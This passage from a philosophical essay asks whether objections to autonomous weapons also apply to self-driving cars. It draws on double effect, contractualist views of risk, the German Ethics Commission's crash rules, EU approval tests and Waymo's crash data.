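A more serious problem is that the account also applies to unintended killing. Skerker and colleagues think that civilians, too, give up some protection against being killed as a side effect of attacks, but only to attackers who understand the value of life. On their view, a robot could wrong a civilian it killed unintentionally in a lawful attack, even if a human would have judged the same number of deaths acceptable. If unintended deaths in war require human judgement, unintended deaths on the road may require it too. The account would then support refusing machines in many more fields, which the appeal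 to intention was supposed to avoid.

This argument rests on the disputed idea that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to fight. Skerker and colleagues don't try to settle that dispute, and say their account can explain why people dislike autonomous weapons whether or not the idea is correct. But if the idea is wrong, their account explains the dislike without justifying it.

### One death in four ways

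The doctrine of double effect treats intended deaths as harder to justify than deaths that are foreseen but not intended, so it might seem to count against autonomous weapons but not self-driving cars. A rough test is to imagine that the victim escapes unharmed. If the plan would then fail, the harm was probably intended as a means to the end; otherwise, it was probably a side effect.

In each of these cases, one person dies:

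| What happens | If the victim had escaped | What double effect implies |
|---|---|---|
| A weapon finds and shoots an enemy soldier | The attack would have failed | The death is intended, so it needs a special justification, such as the soldier's liability to be killed |
| A weapon destroys an ammunition depot, and the commander foresees that a civilian watchman will die | The depot would still be gone | The death is a side effect, and acceptable if the depot matters enough and there is no safer way to destroy it |
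| A car swerves away from five pedestrians and hits another | The five would still be safe | The death is a side effect, and saving five people may justify it |
| A car with failed brakes steers into a pedestrian, whose body stops it before it reaches five others | The five would have died | The car uses an innocent person as a means, which is wrong or at least much harder to justify |

Under double effect, the verdict depends on how the victim's death contributes to the plan, not on whether the machine is a weapon. The strike on the depot resembles the swerve, while the car that uses someone as a brake resembles the weapon that shoots a soldier. The car's action is harder to defend than the weapon's, because the pedestrian has done nothing that makes them liable to be killed. Someone who relies on double effect should therefore be willing to accept some autonomous attacks and should reject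 some possible cars.

The doctrine still supports a difference between the two technologies in their ordinary use. Shooting soldiers is the normal function of a weapon designed to attack people, whereas a carmaker could forbid its cars to use anyone as a brake and lose almost nothing. But the doctrine applies equally to people, so the first verdict would be the same if a human sniper shot the soldier.

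Engineers might defend the car in the last case by saying that it needs only the pedestrian's body, and that they would be glad if she survived. A commander could likewise say that capturing the enemy soldiers would do just as well. Philosophers disagree about how narrowly to define what someone intends, but a critic who uses a narrow definition to excuse the car can't then use a broader one to condemn the weapon.

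It may also be hard to tell which case has occurred. Eggert imagines an autonomous weapon that kills several civilians and destroys a nearby weapons factory. It may have attacked the factory and killed the civilians as a side effect, or someone may have hacked it to attack the civilians, and the factory's destruction was incidental. If investigators can't find out why the weapon fired, they lack information they need to judge the deaths. They would face the same problem after a crash if they couldn't tell whether the car had swerved around five people or used someone to stop itself.

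### Prohibitions that might disappear

Eggert also raises a stranger possibility with a well-known pair of examples. A runaway trolley is heading for five people. Many philosophers think a bystander may divert it onto another track, where it will kill one person, but may not push someone off a footbridge so that his body stops it. These cases differ in much the same way as the car that swerves and the car that uses a pedestrian as a brake.

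The push may be wrong partly for *agent-centred* reasons, which concern the person who pushes and how she treats the victim, as well as what the victim suffers. A robot on the bridge would have no attitude towards anyone. If the prohibition depends on features that only a human agent has, it might not apply to the robot, and an act that is wrong for a person could be permissible for a machine. Eggert calls this the problem of *perverting permissibility*. She asks how it could be wrong to put the robot on the bridge if it is permissible for the robot to push the man.

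One answer is that a person who places a robot somewhere to push someone has the intention that the robot lacks. A homeowner who rigs a shotgun to fire at whoever opens the door can't escape blame by arguing that the gun had no intentions. The same applies to a commander who sends a robot to shoot civilians.

The answer works less well when nobody planned the act. Suppose a car learns from millions of simulated crashes that hitting a soft obstacle slows it down, so it steers into a pedestrian to save five others. If the engineers notice this behaviour in testing and sell the car anyway because it saves many lives overall, they foresee that it will sometimes use people this way but do not intend it. An act that would be wrong under double effect if a driver did it deliberately might then count as a side effect of selling a safer car.

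Eggert suggests focusing on the people whom the machine might harm. Engineers could, for instance, give an autonomous weapon the rule "never kill civilians", and a similar rule could forbid a car to use anyone as a brake. A pedestrian's right not to be used in this way doesn't depend on what a driver is thinking, or on whether there is a driver. The engineers would then have to remove such behaviour from the car even though they never intended it.

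This seems a sensible way to protect pedestrians and civilians, but it doesn't help someone who objects to robots killing enemy soldiers. If killing on purpose is wrong because of the killer's attitude, a robot has no attitude, so its killing may be less objectionable than a rifleman's. If killing on purpose is wrong because it violates the victim's rights, a soldier who is liable to be killed has lost the relevant right, whether the killer is a robot or a rifleman.

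The critic therefore has to rely on the dignity argument and say that the soldier still has a right to have a human being decide on his death, and must also explain why a pedestrian has no such right against a self-driving car. One possible explanation is that the soldier is singled out to die, unlike the victim of an ordinary crash, and a decision to single a person out ought to come from another person. This would exempt most self-driving cars, but it would also cast doubt on artillery fire, where the officer often chooses a place rather than a person.

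## The case that fair risk and consent make the difference

Another approach is to compare the people each machine might kill, rather than the machines themselves or their commanders' intentions. On this view, a machine may make decisions that lead to deaths if the people exposed to it benefit from the arrangement or have consented to it. A pedestrian may be safer once computers drive the cars. A healthy person may be glad that hospitals have a good rule for sharing out livers, since she might need one someday. The people in a village under attack usually gain nothing from the attacking army's weapons and never agreed to face them.

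Few pedestrians have consented to anything, so the argument depends heavily on whether a gain in safety can take the place of consent.

### Risks that everyone has reason to accept

Scanlon's moral theory, *contractualism*, holds that an act is right only if we can justify it to each person it affects, using principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object only on their own behalf, so the complaints of any number of people with headaches can't add up to outweigh that of one person who would die. Roughly, we should choose the option that leaves the strongest individual complaint as weak as possible.

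This creates a problem with risk, because almost any common activity eventually kills someone, and the victim's complaint is far stronger than anyone's complaint about giving the activity up. Fried (2012) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that contractualist principles either end up adding people's interests together after all or would forbid all ordinary conduct.

The philosopher Johann Frick tries to solve this with *ex ante contractualism*, as Rüger explains in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018). Frick considers each person's complaint before anyone knows the outcome, discounting the harm by how unlikely it is. In his main example, a virus will kill a million children unless we treat them. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 would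 probably die. Frick chooses the riskier vaccine because someone who cared about only one child would choose it for that child, whichever child that was.

He would reject a vaccine that was certain to cure 999,000 children and fail 1,000 others whose names we knew. The expected number of deaths is the same, but nobody could tell those 1,000 children that the vaccine was a good bet for them.

If self-driving cars lowered everyone's *ex ante risk*, everyone would have a reason to accept them, including the people they later killed. But a new technology can make most people safer while putting a few at greater risk.

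### The cyclists

Suppose a million people each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying on the roads in a given year. Self-driving cars would cut this to 1 in 100,000 for 900,000 of them. The other 100,000 are cyclists, whose movements the cars predict badly, and their risk would rise to 1 in 8,000.

| | People | Expected deaths now | Expected deaths with self-driving cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclists | 100,000 | 10 | 12.5 |
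| Everyone else | 900,000 | 90 | 9 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 100 | 21.5 |

The cars would save 78.5 lives a year on average, but they would raise each cyclist's risk by 1 in 40,000. Banning them would leave everyone else's risk about 1 in 11,000 higher than if they were allowed. Whether the cyclists can block the cars depends on how we measure a complaint. If its strength depends on what a person stands to lose, each non-cyclist's complaint is more than three times as strong as each cyclist's, and the cars may go ahead. If it depends on how badly off a person would be, the cyclists can block the cars, because the greatest risk anyone faces is 1 in 8,000 with the cars and 1 in 10,000 without them. That second result is hard to accept, because an average of 78.5 more people would die each year to spare each cyclist such a small increase in risk.

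*Nonconsequentialist Precaution* (Morgan-Knapp, 2015) sets a stricter standard, which would allow a risky activity only if nobody can expect to lose by it. The cyclists could then object, but this needn't lead to a ban. Regulators can require extra safety for those likely to lose or give them a share of the benefits.

Suppose slowing the cars down near bicycles would bring the cyclists' risk back to 1 in 10,000, but the resulting traffic would leave everyone else's risk at 1 in 50,000. Ten cyclists and 18 other people would die, which is 6.5 more deaths than under the original plan but 72 fewer than with human drivers. Someone who cares only about the total would choose the original plan. By Morgan-Knapp's standard, the slower cars are better unless the cyclists get some other benefit.

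That benefit could be money or better cycle lanes. Morgan-Knapp points out that paying people after an accident does nothing for someone who dies almost instantly, so some benefits may have to come beforehand. But paying only beforehand seems wrong too. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to debris from a passing aeroplane. He had a one-in-a-million chance of this injury, and fully compensating him would cost $500,000. Giving everyone under the flight path 50 cents in advance has the same expected value for each of them, so ex ante contractualism gives no reason to prefer paying the injured. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell Jeb that he has already had his 50 cents.

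### The person who ends up dead

Jeb's case illustrates a general objection that ex ante contractualism neglects the person who actually suffers the harm. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, describes an example by Sophia Reibetanz Moreau. A hundred labourers are about to work in a field with an unexploded mine that is certain to injure one of them. Only you can remove it, but doing so would give you pneumonia, which is a tenth as bad as the injury. Each labourer has a 1% chance of being injured, so each one's complaint, discounted by that chance, is only a tenth as strong as yours. Ex ante contractualism therefore lets you leave the mine where it is, even though somebody is certain to be badly hurt.

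Rüger imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in separate boxes. You must choose whether he kills the person in the last box or permanently disfigures the other 25. If you can see that Zeta is in the last box, contractualists will tell you to save her, because her complaint is the strongest. If you can't see who is in which box, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the last one, and on Rüger's figures it is in each hostage's interest that you choose the killing. Rüger doesn't believe that being unable to see into the boxes could make it right to sacrifice the person in the last one.

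One response, in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, is to discount complaints only according to the objective risk of harm, not our ignorance of who will be harmed. The hostage in the last box would then keep her full complaint, because it is already settled who is there. But Rüger doubts that objective chances exist.

Self-driving cars raise the same difficulty over time. Engineers who choose how the cars drive don't know whom the cars will kill, but in an emergency a car may have one particular pedestrian in front of it. Frick's *decomposition test* requires each voluntary act in a plan with several stages to be justifiable to everyone at the time it happens. The test rules out a lottery that selects a few unwilling people for painful medical experiments, even if the medical advances would improve everyone's prospects. When the experiments begin, the lottery can no longer be justified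 to the subjects as a good bet for them.

A car that swerves into one pedestrian to save five seems to fail the test for the same reason. A car that drives slightly too close to cyclists may pass, since the risk to each cyclist stays small. The test covers voluntary acts, though, and the last voluntary act before a crash may be selling the car. The test has to cover what machines do as well, because otherwise people could make the medical lottery acceptable by having a robot carry out the experiments.

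Even Frick doesn't think that individual complaints settle everything. He imagines a choice between rescuing Jones, a trapped miner, and spending the money on cutting 100 other miners' risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. The safety work would be expected to save two lives, but Frick would rescue Jones, because nobody else has as strong a complaint. In *Treatment versus prevention in the fight against HIV/AIDS*, Frick likewise questions the claim that there is no moral basis for favouring identified patients over the people whom prevention would save. But he accepts that numbers could outweigh Jones's complaint if there were 1,000 other miners and the safety work would be expected to prevent 20 deaths. The number of lives the cars would save might also outweigh the cyclists' complaint.

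### What soldiers accept from each other

Skerker and colleagues argue that soldiers have given up their right not to be attacked, but only by enemies who can have duties. Robots cannot, so on this account any consent soldiers seem to have given to the risk of being killed does not cover attacks by robots. The argument starts from a general duty to support just institutions, including foreign ones, which requires a soldier to let foreign soldiers do their job even when that includes attacking him. No international authority can reliably say which side's war is just, so the permission to attack has to apply to both sides. In return, rules against needless suffering protect each soldier.

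Soldiers give up one protection to one group of people, rather than the whole right to life, which would let anyone permissibly kill them. A wounded soldier therefore can't reasonably resent the enemy rifleman who shot him, but he can resent an officer who sent a robot. Skerker and colleagues think a robot is even less able than a sociopath to grasp what it is doing, because a sociopath at least values his own life. They would also object to an army of trained dogs or of children.

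None of this is consent in the ordinary sense, because nobody asks recruits whether they accept the arrangement. Skerker and colleagues say only that we can model soldiers as having accepted it. They limit the account to volunteers, who took on the role by enlisting, and leave out the more complex argument that conscripts would need.

Conscripts are a serious problem for the account. If soldiers lose the right by choosing to enlist, a conscript still has it, and a rifleman who shoots him wrongs him just as a robot would. The account would then give no reason to object to the robot in particular. If choice isn't necessary, the arrangement must rest on duty or mutual benefit. But soldiers might benefit more from a robot that was better than people at recognising surrender. Skerker and colleagues can reply that a robot can't hold the permission, however much soldiers would benefit, because it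 can't have duties. In that case the objection rests on the robot's lack of moral understanding rather than on consent or fair risk.

Long-range weapons show this too. Skerker and colleagues allow an officer on a submarine to fire at distant soldiers because he chooses the target. If he fires one missile at a base with ten identical barracks and picks the building at random, each soldier has a 1 in 10 chance of being in it. The chance is the same if sophisticated software in the missile picks the building at random, yet Skerker and colleagues would presumably object only to the software's choice.

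An army that sends robots while its own soldiers stay at home does seem to divide risk unfairly. The enemy's soldiers would still face death, and their permission to shoot back would be much less useful. The account may therefore seem to support this complaint too. But an army that attacks only with cruise missiles or remotely piloted drones divides the risk in much the same way, so the complaint doesn't single out autonomous weapons.

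### Whether a car may favour its passengers

Eggert argues that the right principles for cars, weapons and human beings may all differ. One of her reasons is the *problem of partiality*. People are allowed to give their own lives some priority, so a driver doesn't have to steer off a cliff to save five strangers. But a government must treat its citizens' lives as equally valuable, so it might have to stop cars from favouring their passengers, even where a driver would be allowed to favour herself. Eggert leaves open whether it should, and whether manufacturers, the state or individual citizens should decide.

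The driver's freedom may be narrower than this comparison suggests. Refusing to die for five strangers is much easier to defend than steering into a cyclist to save oneself. If drivers may not steer into the cyclist, a rule that stops cars from doing so matches the rule for people. Whether cars may favour their passengers also depends on how the risk is shared. If everyone spent half their time in cars and half on bicycles, they might all accept cars that slightly favoured passengers, since each person would get the advantage in turn. People who only cycle would not have that reason to accept them.

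Eggert thinks that weapons, too, need different principles from the people they replace. A terrified soldier with little information may have a partial excuse for shooting a civilian, but a robot can't have one, so she concludes that its rules must be stricter. This doesn't quite follow. An excuse reduces the soldier's blame without making the shooting permissible, so the rule against shooting civilians can be the same for both.

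She calls the overall pattern *double divergence*. She assumes, though some philosophers disagree, that the same principles govern what people may do in war and in ordinary life. She thinks the principles for machines do differ, since cars should minimise overall harm while weapons should attack only people who are liable to be killed. The principles for each machine also differ from those for a human in the same situation.

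If Eggert is right, someone can accept the car and reject the weapon without contradiction, because different principles apply to each. But a single principle can also require different things in different circumstances. "Never harm people who aren't liable to it without a very strong reason" would require a car to avoid everyone and a weapon to avoid civilians. Anyone who appeals to separate principles still has to explain why they are separate, since otherwise the same appeal could defend any pair of verdicts.

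### A weapon that lowers everyone's risk

Simpson and Müller hold that the crucial question about killer robots is whether they redistribute risk fairly, and expect some robots to do so. Suppose a million civilians live in a war zone, where attacks by human soldiers would kill 1 in 1,000 of them and attacks by robots 1 in 5,000. Using robots would reduce the expected number of civilian deaths from 1,000 to 200 and make every civilian safer. Enemy soldiers would be safer too, because the robots would be better at recognising surrender. Someone who accepts self-driving cars because they lower everyone's risk seems to have the same reason to accept these robots.

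They might reply that the villagers are safer only compared with an attack by soldiers, and would be safer still if nobody attacked. A mugger who buys a gun with a better safety catch reduces the risk to his victims, but they still haven't agreed to be robbed. This is a good objection to an unjust attack, but it applies equally when soldiers carry out the attack. If the attack is justified and would happen anyway, the fair comparison is with the soldiers the robots replace. If the robots would make wars more likely, they may no longer lower everyone's risk.

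Villagers also have no say in how an enemy programs its robots, whereas cyclists can press their council to slow cars down. Morgan-Knapp discusses a proposal by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if, among other conditions, the practice works to her advantage and she has as much influence over her exposure as everyone in her position could feasibly have. The difference in influence would remain however accurate the robots became. But villagers have no say in an enemy pilot's orders either, so their lack of influence gives them no special reason to object to a machine.

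The gains from real weapons may be spread much less evenly than those from the robots in this example. On the Blog of the APA, Riesen argues that if autonomous weapons followed the laws of war just as well as remotely piloted drones do, states would be obliged to use them, partly because fewer of their own personnel would suffer psychological harm. Weapons that only met that standard would be no safer for the villagers than drones, and the attacking side would get most of the benefit.

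Fair risk therefore supports only a contingent objection to autonomous weapons. Skerker and colleagues object in principle, and their objection is meant to hold even if robots minimised deaths among civilians and among soldiers on both sides. They take no position on whether it outweighs those benefits. On their account, a robot could wrong a villager by killing her even though its use had made her safer. She might still prefer a 1 in 5,000 chance of being killed by a robot to a 1 in 1,000 chance of being killed by someone who could understand what her life was worth. If all the villagers would make that choice, it is hard to see how refusing to use the robots could be for their sake.

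## Self-driving cars that choose whom to hit

It is easier to argue that a self-driving car imposes risk fairly than that a weapon does, at least if the car only crashes less often than human drivers do. The argument is harder to make if the car sometimes chooses whom to hit, because a car that can't stop in time and steers towards one person rather than another seems to do just what people object to in an autonomous weapon. Whether real cars do this depends on what we count as a crash trade-off.

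### Choosing a victim, following a rule, leaving a gap

In the best-known trade-off, a car explicitly chooses a victim in an emergency. In *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, Lin (2016) imagines a car that will kill an eight-year-old girl if it swerves left, an 80-year-old grandmother if it swerves right, and both if it does neither. To choose between them for a reason, the car would have to detect both people, compare them and steer towards one.

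A rule written in advance can determine who gets hit without the car comparing the people at risk. If a car always brakes in its lane instead of swerving, whoever is in that lane bears the risk. Everyday driving also shifts risk between people, as when a car gives a cyclist more or less room.

Every driver, human or automated, makes these everyday trade-offs. Ethics Alarms (2017), a blog, describes a 2014 Google patent for a car that keeps away from a truck on one side by moving closer to a car on the other. Google may never have used the technique, but human drivers do the same thing.

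Rules written in advance are also easy to find. In the European Union's approval tests for fully automated vehicles, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. If the pedestrian steps out from behind something, the vehicle must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. Once it can no longer avoid a collision, it may switch to making it less severe, but only if the manufacturer can show that this makes both its occupants and other road users safer.

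One of these rules weighs some people's safety against other people's. Hard braking can throw standing passengers to the floor, so when another vehicle cuts in front of a shuttle carrying them, the EU formula assumes the shuttle brakes at 2.4 metres per second squared, compared with 6 for a vehicle whose passengers all wear seat belts. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, the shuttle has to avoid the crash only if it has more than 3.63 seconds to do so, compared with 1.64 seconds for the vehicle with belted passengers. But when a pedestrian or cyclist is in danger, the formula assumes 6 even if passengers are standing. In effect, the regulators expect passengers to risk a worse fall for a pedestrian than for the people in another car. A shuttle may brake harder than these minimum standards require, but the rule could still determine who gets hurt.

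Neither the EU scenarios nor the safety data from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, describe a car that explicitly compares two people and chooses which to hit. The closest thing to a manufacturer's statement is a 2014 remark by Sebastian Thrun, the founder of Google X, quoted in Ethics Alarms. He said that a car unable to escape a collision "would go for the smaller thing". This rule is about objects, but Lin pointed out that the smaller thing could be a pushchair.

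Real deaths have looked different from the thought experiments. Endeavors' *Machine Morality* (2020) describes the first time a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. An Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a four-lane road in Tempe, Arizona. Nothing in the account suggests the car was choosing between her and anyone else.

### Ranking victims and letting the car choose

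Most of the famous research is about explicit choices. In 2015 Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ran six online surveys with 1,928 participants for *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, which *Science* published in 2016. In one survey, 76% of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval fell when people imagined a relative beside them in the car, but the average stayed above the midpoint of a 100-point scale.

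But they didn't want to buy such a car. The median likelihood of buying one that would sacrifice the buyer and the relative was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers. Participants also disliked the idea of a law requiring the sacrifice, and their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car fell from 59 without the law to 21 with it. They wanted other people to own cars that would sacrifice their passengers, but didn't want to own one themselves. This needn't be inconsistent, because people can believe something is right and still not want to do it, as many do about giving to charity.

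The Moral Machine, an online game that the same three researchers helped to create, collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each screen showed a car that couldn't stop and two possible outcomes, and players clicked on the one they preferred. In the results, published in *Nature* in 2018, the strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Players were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. They also tended to spare doctors and executives over homeless people, and fit people over overweight ones.

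Yochanan Bigman, who worked with Gray on machines and moral decisions, thought these preferences came partly from the game's format. According to Endeavors, when he asked people directly what they wanted, they preferred cars that ignored age, gender and social status, an option the game didn't offer. A player who thinks age shouldn't matter still has to choose, and may save the child as a tie-breaker. If nearly everyone breaks the tie the same way, a weak preference looks strong, because the percentages measure how many people lean each way, not how strongly. Direct questions can understate such preferences, because people may give the answer that sounds most decent.

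More realistic settings don't fully solve the problem. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) had participants drive a virtual car towards groups of avatars. The drivers mostly spared the larger number, and it made little difference whether some of the avatars were on a pavement. But people may want a machine to act differently from how they drive themselves. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) warns against drawing early conclusions about self-driving cars from surveys and thought experiments.

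None of these studies establishes that people want the car to choose. In one of the surveys by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 376 people rated the sacrifice as equally moral whether a human or an algorithm carried it out, with a median of 70 out of 100. But Bigman and Gray found that people much preferred a human driver to a program for making life-and-death decisions. The two results are compatible because the first concerns the act and the second concerns who should decide. People can approve of what an algorithm did without wanting algorithms to make such decisions. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development acknowledges on its *Sample Project* page about the Moral Machine that people may be uncomfortable with AI making them without human oversight.

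Later research has paid more attention to ordinary mistakes. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2024) reviews experiments in which people judge a crash more harshly when a self-driving car causes it than when a human does, though they blame the human more if the two share control and both fail. People also demand far more safety from the car than human drivers provide, partly because they overrate their own driving. The median driver in a representative American sample claimed to be in the top quarter, and thought that two-thirds of crashes would disappear if everyone drove like them. These findings count against a simple double standard in favour of cars, which would make people especially lenient towards machines on the road.

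### Crash rules and targeting rules

Lin argues that programming a car to prefer one kind of collision over another "very much resembles a targeting algorithm". Suppose a car has to hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. The rider with the helmet is more likely to survive, so a car that minimises harm will steer into him. For the same reason, it might steer into a Volvo instead of a flimsier car. The car would therefore choose to hit people because they had taken more care to protect themselves.

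He adds that programmers can't use a driver's excuse of having had only a second or two to react. In this respect, an engineer who assigns penalties to different collisions is more like an officer drawing up a list of targets than a frightened driver.

The best reply is that the car's purpose doesn't require hitting either motorcyclist. If both riders got out of the way, the car would still have done what its makers wanted, whereas an attack on enemy soldiers fails if the soldiers escape. Unlike a targeting algorithm, which searches for people to hit, a crash algorithm searches first for a way to hit nobody and then for the least bad alternative. This reply covers the helmet case and most others in the literature, but not a car that uses a pedestrian's body as a brake.

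Lin claims only a resemblance, and part of it holds despite the reply. The rider with the helmet can still complain that the rule unfairly puts him at greater risk for being careful, but not that anyone is trying to kill him. Lin also worries that riders would stop wearing helmets to avoid becoming the preferred target. Few would have good reason to, since the rule would affect almost no crashes and a helmet helps in any of them.

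The resemblance matters more to people whose objection to autonomous weapons is that software sorts human beings by their sensor profiles. A car that looks for helmets to decide whom to hit does the same. These critics can accept a car that tells a pedestrian from a lamp post, because it does so to protect the pedestrian. But they should reject the helmet rule, whatever the car's makers intend.

### The hijacked airliner

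A German case about hijacked aircraft tested whether the state may sacrifice a few people to save many. The Aviation Security Act allowed the armed forces to shoot down a plane that hijackers meant to use as a weapon. Four lawyers, a patent attorney and a flight captain challenged this power, and the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) struck it down.

The court held that the state may not kill innocent passengers and crew to save people on the ground, because doing so treats them as mere objects of a rescue operation. It rejected the argument that killing them is justified because they would die soon anyway, since a person's dignity doesn't depend on how long they have left to live. It called the idea that passengers consent to this by boarding "an entirely preposterous fiction". The judges also doubted that a minister on the ground could know what was happening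 on board, but their main objection didn't depend on that doubt.

They did not object in the same way to shooting down a pilotless plane, or one carrying only attackers. Attackers create the danger and can end it by giving up, so on this reasoning, making them bear the consequences respects them as responsible people. The whole provision was still invalid, because the federal parliament had no power to pass it.

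The court described the passengers' deaths as a means of saving others. The doctrine of double effect would probably classify them as a side effect, because destroying the plane would have worked just as well if the passengers had parachuted to safety. One could reply that firing a missile at a full airliner is too close to killing the passengers for this distinction to matter. But if we define intention narrowly, the court's principle protects more people than a rule against intending anyone's death.

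Eleven years later, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) had to decide what this meant for cars. The transport minister had appointed the commission, and its chairman was a former judge of the court.

| What the software does | The Commission's position |
|---|---|
| Damages property or hurts an animal to spare a person | Required, where technically feasible |
| Prefers a victim because of age, gender, or physical or mental condition | Forbidden |
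| Follows a general rule that reduces the number of people injured | May be justifiable |
| Sacrifices someone uninvolved to protect those who created the risk | Forbidden |
| Kills one person in an emergency to save several others | Wrong |
| Saves as many as possible when all of them are already in imminent danger | No agreement |

The Commission permits general rules because nobody knows who the victims will be when engineers write a rule for cars, whereas a government that orders pilots to fire at an airliner knows whom it is about to kill. If the rule lowers every road user's risk equally, the Commission reasons, it was in the interest of the later victims too. It compares this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. Frick defends his riskier vaccine in much the same way.

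But the permission is hard to reconcile with the ban on killing one person to save several. Suppose a car that follows the rule "hit as few people as possible" encounters five people in its lane and one on the pavement. The rule may have improved everyone's chances when the engineers wrote it, but by the time the car turns towards the pavement, following the rule means making the sacrifice that the Commission calls wrong. The swerve also seems to fail Frick's decomposition test.

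One way to reduce the conflict is to ask who was already in danger. If a car is sliding on ice towards four people and can only steer towards three of them or towards the fourth, all four are already at risk. The Commission's rule about uninvolved people seems to protect the person on the pavement, who was not in danger. The Commission's members couldn't agree on the case in which everyone is in danger, though some thought it reasonable to lose as few lives as possible.

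The Commission doubted that software should settle genuine dilemmas. A driver who kills one person to save others acts unlawfully in Germany, but a court may excuse him after looking at what happened. The Commission held that nobody could turn such a judgement of one past case into a general rule written beforehand. *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, a Technical University of Munich interview with a Commission member, has the headline "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies". The guidelines had no legal force, but in 2021 Germany passed a law that bars driverless cars from weighing lives by personal characteristics.

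### Waymo's record and the freeway ban

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo reports that they had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It also reports 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death, about three instead of 58. It puts the reduction in injury crashes at 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists.

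An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller benefit on a broader measure, crashes serious enough to report to the police. Over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, though its rate in Austin was higher than theirs, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Quartz (2026) notes that the cars in Waymo's own data drive only on city roads that the company has already mapped.

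Waymo's cars have done less well on freeways. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from the state's freeways, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones, and a widely shared video showed one trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. The department called this "an imminent hazard to public safety", and the ban will last until Waymo fixes the problems. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas of the country where it had offered them, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, so none of this contradicts its figures.

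The crash figures and the ban provide almost no evidence about whether self-driving cars explicitly choose whom to hit. A fleet could injure 82% fewer people and still be programmed to hit the lighter vehicle, because emergencies in which that rule applied would be too rare to affect the totals. Driving into a construction zone can endanger workers, but it is a mistake about where to drive, and we can't infer from it whose life the car would put first.

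The figures are more informative about everyday risk. Waymo's data show nothing like the earlier example, in which cyclists became less safe when self-driving cars arrived. Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists all seem to benefit, even though most of them never chose to share the road with the cars. The benefits differ, so they don't meet the Commission's demand for an equal reduction if that demand is taken literally, but none of these groups as a whole has an obvious complaint. Smaller groups might, because totals for all pedestrians could hide a problem affecting wheelchair users, for instance.

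### Banning human drivers

In 2017 Robert Sparrow, the philosopher who wants a treaty against autonomous weapons, published *When human beings are like drunk robots* with Mark Howard. They argued that it is wrong to sell self-driving cars that are more dangerous than human drivers. In their view, though, once the cars pose less risk to other people than human drivers do, the law should forbid humans to drive, because a person at the wheel would be the moral equivalent of a drunk robot.

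Waymo's figures suggest that its cars may already meet this condition on some city streets. But the comparison is with the average driver, and that average includes people who are drunk or texting. A sober driver in a modern car with automatic braking would be harder to beat, so the first step might be to enforce the laws against bad human driving. The German Commission rejects compulsory automation if safety is the only reason for it, and counts the enjoyment of driving among the freedoms at stake. This is a weak answer to Sparrow and Howard, who are concerned with the danger to other people, because we already forbid drunk driving even to those who would enjoy it.

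Sparrow can consistently want machines to replace human drivers and want to ban them from choosing human targets in war. His argument about respect concerns how an attacker treats the people he sets out to kill. A driver normally doesn't set out to kill anyone, so replacing the driver doesn't remove a relationship of respect.

Sparrow's other arguments are harder to reconcile with accepting self-driving cars. The responsibility gap would also exist on roads where every driver is a machine. He refuses to excuse negligent soldiers by comparing them with worse ones, yet the case against human drivers depends on this sort of comparison. He could reply that using the safest driver available isn't negligent, but a commander could say the same about using the most careful weapon available.

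One person can therefore hold both views if their objection to weapons is that it is wrong to kill someone on purpose without respect. But the objection then covers fewer weapons. Suppose an autonomous weapon attacked only empty ammunition trucks and killed fewer bystanders than human pilots did. By the reasoning about drunk robots, an army that was going to attack the trucks anyway should use the autonomous weapon instead of pilots.

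### What the four views predict

People are also uneasy about cars that choose whom to hit. Germany forbids cars to choose victims by age, and people whom Bigman asked directly wanted cars to ignore such characteristics. This suggests that hostility to autonomous weapons isn't only a prejudice against weapons, and that people react to what a machine does as well as to what kind of machine it is. Philosophers may still treat the responsibility gap more leniently in cars than in weapons.

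Someone who refuses to let machines decide who lives or dies in any field should object to all of these trade-offs. The Commission comes close to this view on emergencies when it expresses doubts about programming cars for dilemmas. But it accepts general rules that reduce injuries, and the EU has written rules about whom a shuttle must brake hard for. If the refusal also covered how much room a car leaves a cyclist, it would rule out every self-driving car.

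If intentional killing is special, there should be a sharp moral difference between a car that uses a pedestrian's body to stop itself and one that swerves into a pedestrian to avoid hitting five others. Under the German rules, both are wrong, even though the death in the second case would be a side effect.

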